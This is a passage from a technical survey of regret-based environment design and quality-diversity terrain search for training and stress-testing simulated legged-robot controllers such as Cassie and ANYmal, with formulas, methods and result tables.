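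The most common estimate is positive value loss:

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ · δₖ), with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

Here T is the length of the run, rₖ is the reward at step k, V(s) is the critic's prediction in state s, and γ and λ are constants just below 1 that shrink the weight of later steps. If both constants are 1, the inner sum is the reward the robot went on to collect minus the reward the critic predicted. Suppose the critic predicts 5 at the start of a run. A run that collects 8 contributes 3 at that step, and one that collects 1 contributes 0.

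Positive value loss is high where the robot does better than predicted. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) call this a mismatch with regret in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. It still makes some sense as an objective, though. Suppose the robot gets a reward of R for crossing and nothing for falling, and crosses with probability p. An accurate critic predicts pR at the start. Successful runs beat this by R(1 − p) and happen with probability p, so the first step contributes p(1 − p)R to the loss on average. This is zero for terrain that the robot always or never crosses, and largest for terrain that it crosses half the time.

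The other common score, maximum Monte Carlo, averages R_max − V(sₜ) over the run, where R_max is the best return so far on that terrain. With an accurate critic, its value at the start of the run is (1 − p)R for any terrain the robot has crossed at least once. This equals the true regret if a perfect controller would always cross. On hard terrain, the robot needs many attempts to get the first success that this score relies on.

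Both derivations depend on the critic. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked the scores on 2,500 layouts for a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner. The robot's success rate p on these layouts was spread evenly from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo was unrelated to p(1 − p) and rose slightly with p. Positive value loss was weakly related to p(1 − p), but so noisy that layouts the robot had already mastered kept getting high scores. The likely cause is that a critic with a limited view predicts badly. The critic for a blind walking controller could have the same problem, so Gilewicz and colleagues give theirs a 5-by-5 grid of terrain heights that the controller never sees.

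Other work tries to fix the regret estimate. Mead and colleagues look for the moment in a run when the points earned so far plus the points the critic still predicts are highest. If the critic predicts 5 points at the start, and the robot later has 4 points with 5 more predicted, then it could have scored 9 and the regret is at least 4, even if the robot falls a moment later. This holds only if the critic is accurate and the environment has no randomness. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting the next state and proves a tighter bound on the estimation error, provided the weight on the new term matches the size of those errors.

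### Replaying, editing and sampling

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) has no learned generator. It draws terrains at random and keeps a store of those with high scores. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, introduced the version called robust PLR, which repeats one of two steps:

1. With a fixed probability, the program draws a new random terrain, runs the policy on it and computes the score without updating the policy. The terrain enters the store if it scores higher than one already there.
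2. Otherwise, the program draws a terrain from the store, runs the policy, updates it and refreshes the score.

The original PLR also updated the policy in step 1, which Jiang and colleagues proved weakens the guarantee. If a share q of the training runs comes from the store, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the optimum by up to 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q), where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 10 and half the training on random terrain, the bound is 10, the full range of returns, so it gives no guarantee. With q = 1 the excess is zero. The proof assumes that the score is the true regret. Running terrain only to score it also takes simulation steps. In the quadruped benchmark, the methods with a store used a fifth to a quarter of their steps this way.

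A random draw seldom produces terrain that is hard in a useful way once the policy is good. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore build new terrain from old. Their method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), starts from simple environments and adds two steps after each replay:

1. The program makes a small random change to the terrain it has just replayed.
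2. It runs the policy on the changed copy without updating it, and stores the copy if its score is high enough.

In the quadruped version, an edit changes two of the eight terrain parameters by up to a tenth of their range. This can make blocks 6 millimetres taller or a slope 3.8 degrees steeper. The method relies on regret changing smoothly with the parameters, so that terrains similar to a high-regret one also have high regret. This may not always hold, since a slightly wider trench can be just wide enough to catch a foot.

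Editing environments also makes a search better at exploiting a flawed score. In one maze-like environment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an estimate of the best possible return was too low on the environments that mattered, which misled ACCEL, which uses editing, more than robust PLR, which doesn't. An estimator with exact knowledge of the task did better.

Rutherford and colleagues replace the regret estimate with a quantity they can measure directly, the learnability p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a terrain. The first factor is the chance of a run worth learning from, and the second is the room left for improvement. A terrain that the robot crosses half the time gets the maximum of 0.25, and one that it crosses 95% of the time gets 0.05. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, works as follows with its default settings:

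1. The program draws 5,000 random environments and runs the policy for 2,000 steps on each.
2. It measures p on each and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p).
3. For 50 updates, the policy trains on batches of 256 environments, half from this set and half random.
4. The program discards the set and starts again.

The method needs no critic, but it applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure. Like PAIRED's estimate, it also gives high scores to terrain where the outcome depends on chance. If a robot falls half the time because of an unpredictable slip, the terrain gets the maximum score of 0.25, even if no policy could avoid the slip.

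### Regret that training cannot remove

Even an exact measure of regret can steer training badly. For example, a blind robot might face two terrains that feel identical until a foot lands, one with a step up just ahead and the other with a drop. The best controller for the first lifts the foot high, and the best for the second reaches down. Each acts as if it knew what was coming, because the definition of π*_θ allows a different controller for every terrain. A single blind controller has to compromise, so it has some regret that no training can remove.

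Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how such irreducible regret can stall learning. In their example, two T-shaped mazes look the same to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and missing it earns −1. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0 and its regret is 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret is never above 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret eventually proposes only the two T-mazes, and the agent doesn't learn to solve the ordinary ones.

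Their remedy, ReMiDi, plays the regret game in stages:

1. The teacher and the policy train as usual until the teacher settles on a set of high-regret environments.
2. The program fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those environments.
3. The teacher then looks for the highest regret among the environments that the policy can tell apart from that set.
4. The stages repeat until every environment has come up or, in practice, for a small number of rounds.

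Regret on the earlier environments stays the same, and at equilibrium the worst regret on the remaining ones cannot rise. Beukman and colleagues tested this on four simulated robot bodies. Some environments required walking forward, and others required guessing a hidden action for a large reward. The team then scored the policies only on walking. On a two-legged walker, ReMiDi scored 344, while robust PLR with exact regret scored 126 because it had trained mostly on the guessing task.

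The ReMiDi paper uses tasks designed to contain irreducible regret, and it reports that such regret has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also has to determine whether a sequence of sensor readings could have occurred in an earlier environment. A program can work this out exactly in a small maze, but a walking robot's noisy joint readings almost never repeat.

### Testing a finished controller

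All of these methods were designed for training, where an impossible terrain does little harm beyond wasting some simulation time. In a test report, each impossible terrain adds a fall that no engineer can fix, and somebody has to replay the fall to find that out. Impossible terrains also make differences between controllers look smaller. Suppose 80% of a test set is impossible. A controller that crosses 90% of the passable terrain then scores 18%, and one that crosses half of it scores 10%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 8.

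The training scores do not solve this, because they ignore any terrain that the controller never crosses. Learnability is zero at p = 0, and Mead and colleagues set their score to zero for environments that the agent has never solved, since checking exactly whether an environment is solvable is often infeasible. For a tester, the most valuable terrain to find is passable but makes the robot fall every time. The natural score for finding it is the failure rate, 1 − p, but only after impossible terrain has been removed. When Rutherford and colleagues trained on 1 − p, it did as well as learnability on solvable layouts only, but poorly on all layouts because the impossible ones ranked highest.

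A program can check whether a maze has a path to the goal, but there is no equally simple check for whether a legged robot can cross a patch of ground. One option is to filter terrain by the robot's return. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), an earlier method that evolves terrain for a two-legged walker, keeps only terrain on which the walker's return is between 50 and 300. Like the other scores, these hand-set limits exclude terrain where the walker always fails badly.

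Another way to check whether a terrain is passable is to run other controllers on the same robot. One crossing by any of them proves that it is. Failures prove much less, because a controller that falls in 32 out of 32 runs could still have a true success rate of about 9%. Gilewicz and colleagues ran policies from 14 training methods on every test terrain, with 40 runs per method. It would be reasonable to suspect that a terrain is impassable if none of these 560 runs crossed it.

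Some tests are impossible to pass for reasons unrelated to the ground. The same benchmark requires the robot to end far enough from its start, but the commands include turns, so a simulated Spot that followed them perfectly would succeed on only 62% of the terrains. A tester should therefore run each command on flat ground first.

Picking the worst terrains from only a few runs each also makes them look harder than they are. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of 2,000 terrains, each with a true success rate of 50%. After four runs on each, the worst quarter appears to have a success rate of 19%, purely through bad luck. Measuring the chosen terrains on a separate set of runs removes this error.

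For the terrains that remain in doubt, a tester can train a separate antagonist on each one. This comes close to the definition of regret, which compares the controller with the best one for that terrain. Rudin and colleagues needed 20 minutes to train a policy, and at that rate fifty terrains would take about 17 hours. If the antagonist crosses the terrain, the robot's legs and motors are capable of it. If the antagonist received terrain heights and the tested controller is blind, the tester can train a second antagonist without them to find out whether the controller falls because of poor training or missing sensors.

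## How can one find many different failures in a finished controller?

Each terrain takes 20 minutes of antagonist training, so a tester would want fifty terrains to reveal fifty different problems. A search that maximises a single score rarely achieves this, because once it has found a ridge that trips the robot, slightly altered copies of that ridge also score well.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second policy to attack finished ANYmal controllers with pushes, false orientation readings and awkward speed commands. Only 3 of 100 volunteers with a robotics background could make a simulated robot fall in five minutes of pushing it and overriding its commands. Those three averaged 4.0 to 11.5 seconds per fall, against 1.38 seconds for a learned attacker. But each training run of the attacker settled on one way of attacking. Shi and colleagues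 found others by changing the weights in the attacker's reward by hand, which led to one robot's body hitting its own front leg and another's knee motor exceeding its torque limit.

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues built variety into the search. Their study is the most direct example of searching for terrains that make a finished legged robot controller fail, and it also includes a smaller experiment on training.

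### One terrain per cell

Their method belongs to quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution of each kind. The simplest such algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains with the example of robot design. The program searches for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight, rather than the fastest robot overall. The user chooses the features, such as height and weight, and divides each into intervals. This gives a grid, called the archive, in which each cell holds one solution.

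In a terrain search, the solutions are terrains, a high score means that the robot does badly, and the cells stand for different ways of doing badly. MAP-Elites then runs as follows:

1. The program builds some random terrains, runs the robot on each, and places each terrain in the cell that matches what happened. If two terrains belong in the same cell, the one with the higher score stays.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a slightly changed copy of the terrain there.
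3. It runs the robot on the copy to find the copy's score and cell.
4. The copy enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the terrain already there.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time.

A copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a terrain that makes the robot stumble can lead to one that makes it veer sideways. The program cannot produce a terrain for a particular cell on purpose, because nobody knows how the robot will behave on a new terrain until it is tested there.

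Some cells usually stay empty. Mouret and Clune note that this may be because no solution of that kind exists or because the search missed it. A tester therefore can't treat an empty cell as evidence that the controller lacks that weakness.

### Emitters and thresholds

MAP-Elites changes terrains at random, which is slow when a terrain has 64 parameters. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues instead used CMA-MAE, a faster related algorithm. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022) introduced it in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, building on the optimiser CMA-ES.

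CMA-ES keeps a current best guess, here a list of 64 terrain parameters, and a bell-shaped distribution of likely changes around it. In each round it draws a batch of terrains from the distribution and ranks them by score. It then moves the centre towards the best ones and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to them. If raising one bump while narrowing its neighbour has produced high-scoring terrains, the next batch contains more terrains with both changes. The table of 2,080 numbers described earlier stores the shape of this distribution. An emitter consists of one such centre and distribution, and several emitters can fill the same archive at once.

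By itself, CMA-ES would home in on one bad terrain and stay there. CMA-MAE avoids this by giving every cell e a threshold tₑ and ranking each new terrain by how far its score f exceeds the threshold of its cell:

Δ = f − tₑ

If Δ is positive, the terrain enters the cell and the threshold rises:

tₑ ← (1 − r) · tₑ + r · f

The learning rate r lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a cell's threshold is 0, r is 0.5, and an emitter finds terrains with a score of 100 in that cell five times in a row. The values of Δ are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. Because Δ shrinks each time, the cloud gradually moves towards cells with lower thresholds. With r = 1 the values would be 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the emitter would leave before finding the worst terrains of that kind. With r = 0 the threshold never rises and the method is plain CMA-ES.

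An emitter that stops making progress restarts from a random terrain in the archive. Because the threshold lags behind the best score, a new terrain can replace a better one. An implementation therefore has to store the best terrain of each cell separately.

The thresholds also help when many terrains have the same score, as happens when the score only counts falls. The thresholds keep rising in cells that the emitters visit often, which pushes the search towards cells it has rarely visited.

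### What counted as a different failure

The study used two simulated robots: Cassie, which has two legs and a pelvis but no upper body, and ANYmal, the quadruped from earlier sections. The Cassie controller was perceptive and was trained on hand-made terrain with the method and code of Rudin and colleagues. The robot had 20 seconds to cross a 16-metre patch at 0.75 metres per second while facing a goal on the far side. The search used only the results of the runs, so it would work on any controller.

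Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues defined the cells by what went wrong in a run. They recorded five penalties:

- error in forward speed
- error in sideways speed
- error in turning rate
- hard contact between foot and ground
- stumbles, in which a foot hits a vertical surface

The program adds up each of the five penalties over a run, scales them to similar sizes, averages them over 20 runs and divides each by their total. For example, penalties of 4, 1, 1, 3 and 1 become ratios of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Each ratio falls into one of ten intervals, and a sixth feature records whether the pelvis hit the ground in any of the 20 runs, so the grid has 10⁵ × 2 = 200,000 cells.

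Most of these cells must stay empty because the five ratios have to add up to 1. If no ratio falls exactly on a boundary between intervals, the lower ends of the five intervals must add up to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. There are 210, 330, 495 and 715 ways to do that, or 1,750 combinations in total. Each can occur with or without a pelvis collision, so 3,500 cells can be filled. In 625 of the 1,750 combinations, a single penalty makes up at least half of the total, and the search rarely filled those cells.

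Under this definition, failures are grouped by their mixture of penalties rather than by their cause. If a pit and a ridge produce the same mixture, they fall in the same cell and the archive keeps only one of them. Two nearly identical ridges can fill two cells if their ratios are on either side of a boundary. The scaling of the penalties also affects which terrains count as different. The number of filled cells is therefore a poor count of the controller's separate weaknesses, and an engineer still has to sort the terrains by cause.

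### The score and its spread

The score of a terrain S is

f(S) = Σⱼ mean(penⱼ) − Σⱼ std(penⱼ) − 2 · u(S)

where penⱼ is the j-th penalty, and the mean and standard deviation run over the 20 runs. The last term, u(S), is the share of runs without a collision, and it counts as zero if no run has one.

The first term favours difficult terrain. The second penalises variation between runs, because a small change in the robot's starting state can change the rest of the run, and a terrain that looks terrible in one run can be harmless in the next. An engineer who replays such a terrain may never see the failure. Suppose that on one terrain the robot collects a penalty of 6 in every run and always ends with its pelvis on the ground, so the terrain scores 6. On another, the robot collects a penalty of 12 and falls in half the runs, and collects 2 and stays up in the rest. The mean is higher, at 7,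 but the standard deviation is 5 and the last term is 1, so the score is only 1.

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues tested the effect of the standard deviation term by running the search once with it and once without it. Every 50 iterations, they ran the robot 40 times on each terrain in the archive. The penalties varied much less across these repeated runs in the archive built with the term.

The drawback is that the search passes over terrain where the robot falls only occasionally. A staircase on which the robot falls once in 20 climbs loses 1.9 points from the last term and more from the spread. The robot's owner might care more about that staircase than about an odd ridge that makes the robot fall every time.

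The first term has a bias too, towards late falls. Penalties add up over time and a pelvis collision ends the run, so a robot that falls at once accumulates less penalty than one that flounders for 15 seconds and then falls. The collision feature limits this bias, because terrains with a collision compete only with each other, but a late fall still scores higher among those terrains.

### What the search found

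The search used ten emitters, each of which proposed 20 terrains per iteration. The robot ran 20 times on each terrain, so each iteration involved 4,000 runs and took about 30 seconds. After 1,000 iterations, or about 8 hours on two graphics cards, the program had tried 200,000 terrains in 4 million runs.

The Cassie archive then held 930 terrains, filling about a quarter of the 3,500 possible cells. The pelvis hit the ground on 598 of them. The average score levelled off early, at about 4.7, but the archive was still growing slowly when the budget ran out, so a longer search would have found more terrains.

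The count of 598 includes every terrain with at least one collision in 20 runs. A terrain on which the robot falls 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one fall in 20 runs, so it could be classified differently if the program tested it again. On the other 332 terrains, the robot followed its commands badly, stumbled or stamped. Some of these may be mild, because a terrain can fill an empty cell without being compared with another.

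For ANYmal, the search also counted collisions of the thighs and shins, and only a trunk collision ended the run. The number of collisions replaced the yes-or-no feature as a sixth ratio. This archive held 1,129 terrains. Its grid, with ten intervals per ratio, has about 4,800 possible cells, so the larger number of terrains does not mean ANYmal had more weaknesses than Cassie.

Individual terrains are more informative than the totals. For example, the Cassie controller steadily turned to one side on a narrow platform, but only when the platform had one particular width, which Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues had not expected. Stairs and blocks from a standard training grid would probably not have revealed this fault. A search that counted only falls might also have missed it, because the terrain stood out for the controller's error in turning rate.

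On another terrain, Cassie walked off a high platform and landed so badly that its pelvis hit the ground. ANYmal got stuck against an obstacle. On a different terrain, it walked along a ridge with its front left and rear right legs on opposite sides and repeatedly knocked its rear left shin.

These examples are real faults of the simulated controllers, but the search does not check whether a robot could cross the ground at all, and its designers concede that some of the terrain is unrealistic. Each run also used the same speed and a goal straight ahead, so the search can easily miss failures that depend on how the robot approaches an obstacle. When Shi and colleagues gave their attacker the terrain heights, it turned the robot into a bad position at the edge of some stairs before making it fall. It did not turn the robot this way on flat ground.

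### Training on the archive

The second experiment tested whether the archive could improve the controller. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues made three copies of each controller and trained each copy further for the same number of simulation steps. One copy trained only on hand-made terrain. Another trained half on hand-made terrain and half on "hard random" terrain, where every bump had its full height or depth and the other bump parameters were random. The last trained half on hand-made terrain and half on 750 terrains drawn at random from the archive.

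They then tested every copy on hand-made terrain, on hard random terrain, and on archive terrain that the training had not used, with 20 runs per terrain. The success rates were as follows:

| Robot | Test terrain | Trained on hand-made only | Trained on hand-made and hard random | Trained on hand-made and archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie | Hand-made | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassie | Hard random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
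| Cassie | Archive | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| ANYmal | Hand-made | 97.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ANYmal | Hard random | 86.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| ANYmal | Archive | 59.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

On archive terrain, training on the archive gave success rates of 95.7% for Cassie and 91.4% for ANYmal, compared with 74.3% and 59.8% after more training on hand-made terrain. Most of that gain came from training on hard random terrain, which requires no search and takes almost no effort to produce. It accounts for 13 of Cassie's 21 points and 28 of ANYmal's 32. The search added the other 8 points for Cassie and 4 for ANYmal.

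The archive-trained controllers also did best on hard random terrain, ahead of the controllers trained on it. This is the best evidence that what they learned generalizes, though the leads are only 0.8 and 2.2 points. The tables don't include the spread across repeated training runs, so it's hard to say how much of the leads is due to chance.

A run counted as a success if the pelvis or trunk never hit anything, even if the robot didn't reach the goal. The ANYmal that stood stuck against an obstacle would therefore have passed, and a controller could have raised its success rate by moving more cautiously. That is probably not the main explanation, because the average reward also rose, from 16.6 to 23.3 for ANYmal on archive terrain. The retrained ANYmal also got over the obstacle that had stopped the original.

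After retraining, Cassie's controller avoided the bad landing by walking around the highest platform and stepping down from a lower one. That prevents the fall on this terrain, but it doesn't show that the controller can now land from the highest platform.

The archive tests favour the archive-trained controllers, since their training and test terrain came from the same search. For Cassie, the search produced 930 terrains, of which 750 were used for training and the remaining 180 for testing. Emitters draw many terrains from one distribution, so neighbouring cells can hold near-copies, and a controller that had memorised its training terrain would do well on them. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues acknowledge this risk and respond by citing the results on hard random terrain.

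Two further tests would have taken little extra work. Counting the archive terrains that the retrained controllers crossed would have partly addressed the concern that some terrains were impossible to cross. Searching again for failures in the retrained controllers would have shown whether they had fewer weaknesses or only different ones.

Experiments with pushes show why it matters to search again after retraining. In one, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a simple controller without sideways pushes, and their first attacker made it fall by pushing it to the left. After they retrained the controller against that attacker, it resisted such pushes, but a new attacker made it fall by pushing it to the right. When they retrained a much stronger ANYmal controller and attacked it again, the new attacker failed. A new terrain search could likewise succeed or fail, and the 95.7% measures only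 how well Cassie handles failures that the old search had found.

### Later searches against fixed controllers

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes a related search that ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal, has since adopted for testing. It tests the navigation software, which plans a path and steers the robot around obstacles. The search moves, resizes and turns boxes and walls but does not change the ground. It tries to reduce the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle during a run.

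The search produced 429 tests from five starting layouts against one experimental navigation algorithm, which reached its goal in 40.3% of them. A run failed if the robot did not reach the goal in time, for example because it got stuck. A newer algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, but this comparison favors it because the search had picked tests that were hard for the older one. Khatiri and colleagues therefore also ran the search against the newer algorithm, which succeeded in 68.3% of the resulting 422 tests. The gap is still 28 percentage points, so the newer algorithm seems better.

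ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its own software, including four candidates for its next release. All eight engineers in a survey rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, though only three had used it themselves. The improvements they requested included stairs and ramps. The company's locomotion team had begun to adopt a similar search.

The terrain study did not compare its search with simpler ones given the same number of runs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for robot arms in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. They used CMA-MAE to test three finished policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The search changed 25 parameters, such as the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp, and every method got 3,200 runs.

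Plain CMA-ES found about as many scenes with some failures as CMA-MAE did for two of the policies, but fewer for the most robust one. Its scenes also clustered around a few arrangements. Drawing scenes at random from the full ranges worked badly. For the weakest policy, it gave no scenes in which the arm failed only sometimes, because the arm simply failed. Random scenes close to the standard arrangement were usually too easy for the stronger policies. If terrain behaves in the same way, the main reason to use an archive is variety, and it will find more scenes with failures only when the controller is good.

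Zhao and colleagues gave a scene a score of zero if all four of its runs failed, partly because they wanted successful runs to train on. This removes impossible scenes, but also many possible ones. An arm that succeeds in a scene 30% of the time will fail all four runs with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. The terrain study's score instead favours consistent failure, which suits testing better but doesn't exclude impossible terrain.

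Their test of the retrained policies was more demanding than the one for Cassie and ANYmal, because they also tested each policy on scenes from the other searches. The policy retrained on the varied scenes was the most robust of the three. It succeeded in 88% of the random scenes, compared with 78% for the policy trained on random scenes. On the CMA-ES scenes, however, it succeeded in only 58%, compared with 69% for the policy trained on those scenes. Training on a varied archive therefore did not prepare the arm for every failure that a narrower search could find.

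Nobody seems to have published a terrain search against a finished humanoid controller. The nearest humanoid work, *Keep On Going* (2026), uses a learned attacker to disturb the states and actions of a Unitree G1 during training, but does not design terrain. *FCTS* (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds terrain from recorded failures, but uses it to train a quadruped. The method used on Cassie needs only the results of runs, so applying it to a humanoid would mainly require choosing penalties that distinguish the ways a humanoid can fail, such as hitting a railing with an arm.

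## Do regret-driven generators beat hand-made terrain?

Few terrain searches have targeted finished controllers, but researchers have compared many of them for training, by training the same kind of robot on terrain from each one and testing what it learned. On a simple two-dimensional walker, regret-driven generators beat randomly drawn terrain by a wide margin. On simulated quadrupeds, the best of them, ACCEL, roughly ties with the terrain curriculum of Rudin and colleagues, and PAIRED does worse than either. These training comparisons don't measure how well a generator finds faults in a finished controller.

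### Two-dimensional walkers

Most of the early results come from BipedalWalker, a side-on simulation of a two-legged robot. Its perceptive controller receives distances to the ground ahead from a simulated laser scanner and sets the torques at two hips and two knees. Eight parameters set the roughness of the ground, the width of pits, the height of stumps and the size of stairs. A perfect run scores 300 points, and a fall ends the run and deducts 100 points.

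POET, published in 2019, tackles this walker with a growing collection of pairs, each consisting of one terrain and one controller:

1. Every controller trains on its own terrain.
2. The program makes slightly changed copies of the terrains. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard and favours copies unlike the terrains it already has.
3. It tries the controllers on each other's terrains. Where a visitor does better than the resident, it takes the resident's place.

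Swapping controllers between terrains matters because one that is stuck on its own terrain may need a skill that another learned elsewhere. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that POET could not produce its hardest class of terrain without swapping. POET produces a set of specialists, each of which may fail on any terrain but its own, so an engineer who wants a single controller still has to choose one or combine several.

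ACCEL, which edits stored high-regret terrain, trains a single controller instead. Its main walker experiment took 2.07 billion simulated steps, less than 0.5% of POET's total (the paper's introduction says 0.05%). After 30,000 policy updates, ACCEL's walkers averaged close to 75% of the maximum score on the test terrains. This was almost three times the score of the second-best method, robust PLR, which replays high-regret terrain without editing it. PAIRED, domain randomisation and a program that minimised the walker's return did worse. Much of the terrain in the full range is useless for learning, and walkers trained on it may learn to stand still to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling.

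A second experiment used five parameters and 50,000 updates, with ten training runs per method. It included ALP-GMM, which samples terrain where the walker's score is changing fastest. The walkers crossed the following shares of test terrain:

| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs | 2% | 1% | 12% |
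| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extreme mixtures | 1% | 2% | 12% |

The five parameters do not include stairs, so stairs were new to every walker. ACCEL clearly leads on everything except pits, but it still fails on 88% of the extreme mixtures. ACCEL's walkers also faced six extreme terrains rebuilt from the settings that POET's specialists had solved. Walkers from nine of the ten ACCEL runs crossed at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts, which is a low bar. POET's walkers had an easier task, though, because each faced one fixed layout, while ACCEL's got a new layout on every attempt.

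These experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from regret. Each method had the same number of policy updates, but ACCEL used about twice as much simulation as plain randomisation because it also runs terrain only to score it. ACCEL also starts from the easiest terrain. Drawing the starting terrain from the full range instead lowered performance on the walker, where the easy start mattered more than in mazes. The experiments did not include easy terrain without a regret score, or a hand-made curriculum.

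*TRACED*, the 2025 successor to ACCEL, adds a measure of how much training on one terrain helps with others. It averages the drop in estimated regret across the terrains replayed in one round and credits that average to each terrain from the round before. If the estimated regrets of three replayed terrains go from 5, 4 and 3 to 4, 4 and 2, each of those earlier terrains gets a credit of 0.67. The measure is crude because all terrains in the same round get the same credit.

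After 10,000 updates, TRACED's walkers averaged a return of 90 over six test terrains, and ACCEL's averaged 50. Nearly half of that gap comes from the stumps, where TRACED scored 34 (with a standard error of 55) and ACCEL scored −79. The result depends on two weights that the designers tuned on this walker. Changing one of them by 17% or 25% gave averages between 42 and 80 in single runs, and two of the four altered settings scored below ACCEL. Both methods did far worse here than ACCEL did in its original experiment, probably because they had about a twelfth of the simulated steps. TRACED does generate hard terrain sooner. After 10,000 updates, 15% of its stored terrains exceeded at least two of four difficulty thresholds, while ACCEL had none after 20,000.

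### Sampling by learning progress

Regret measures how much better a robot could do on a terrain, while learning progress measures how much better it has just become. Li and colleagues built a terrain curriculum on this idea, called LP-ACRL. It divides training into a fixed list of tasks and tracks the average reward R on each. At every stage j, the progress on task ζ is

LP(ζ) = Rⱼ(ζ) − Rⱼ₋₁(ζ)

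and the next stage samples the task with a probability proportional to exp(LP(ζ)/β), where a smaller β concentrates training on the fastest improvers. Suppose the rewards on three tasks go from 10 to 12, from 20 to 20 and from 5 to 4. With β = 1, the program samples them 84%, 11% and 4% of the time.

The method needs no second controller, critic or ranking of tasks by difficulty. The robot makes no progress on terrain that is impossible or already mastered, so it spends little time on either while it is improving elsewhere. A weakness is that a task the robot is forgetting has negative progress and becomes the least likely choice. Li and colleagues tested using the absolute value of the progress, which would send the robot back to such tasks, but this version did worse because it responded to random changes in the reward.

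Their largest experiment had 600 tasks for the quadruped ANYmal D, combining five ranges of forward speed up to 2.5 metres per second, six ranges of turning rate, five terrain types and four difficulty levels. The hardest stairs had 20-centimetre steps. A task counted as mastered if the robot stayed up for 900 control steps and kept its errors in forward speed and turning rate below 30%. The policy, which received terrain heights, mastered 80% of the tasks within 1,500 updates, while most of the other methods had not reached that level after 3,000. A version of the policy then ran on the physical robot at up to 2.5 metres per second on stairs, slopes and gravel.

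The baselines included uniform sampling, a form of PLR and a hand-made schedule that gradually raised the top speed. They did not include the rule of Rudin and colleagues, which moves each robot to harder terrain when it succeeds and to easier terrain when it does badly. Li and colleagues argue that such rules need a clear order of difficulty, and it is unclear whether running on gravel is harder than walking on stairs. That is a fair reason to want another method, but without a comparison to Rudin's rule, the experiment does not show that LP-ACRL beats the usual curriculum. The terrain was also hand-made, since LP-ACRL only chose how often to use each patch.

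### Fourteen curricula, one learner

In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues compared the regret methods with Rudin and colleagues' rule on five simulated quadrupeds: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, which a Polish university built. They trained five policies per robot with each of 14 curricula, using different random seeds, for 350 training runs in all. For a given robot, the learning algorithm, network and reward stayed the same, and only the choice of terrain differed. Every curriculum got 300 million simulated steps on W01-TEK and a billion on the other robots. Steps used only to score terrain counted towards this total, unlike in the BipedalWalker experiments, but the steps of PAIRED's second walker did not.

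All the terrain comes from the eight-parameter generator described earlier. The curricula are:

- uniform randomisation, which draws all eight parameters from their full ranges
- easy terrain only, which draws the same terrain and shrinks it to a tenth of full difficulty
- mixed difficulty, which shrinks each terrain by a random amount
- the ladder, which is the success-driven rule of Rudin and colleagues
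- robust PLR, and a version of it that scores terrain by learnability, p(1 − p)
- ACCEL and three variants: one with larger edits, one that also scores by learnability, and one that scores by learning progress
- PAIRED and three variants: in one the protagonist imitates the antagonist, in another the two imitate each other, and in the last the program edits stored terrain in place of the learned generator.

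For the ladder, the program draws 256 random terrains at the start and keeps them for the whole run. Each has 11 rungs, from flat ground to full difficulty, and starts on one of the lowest six. After each round, a terrain moves up a rung if at least half of the 32 robots on it succeed, and down if they cover less than half the commanded distance on average. A terrain that passes the top rung restarts on a random rung.

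A run succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least one metre from its start, with that distance scaled to its body size. The robot has 6 seconds, or 15.6 for Spot, which is enough to cover more than three times that distance at top speed. Because the commands include turns, success rates can't exceed about 62% for Spot, 70% for Go1 and Go2, and 95% for Barkour.

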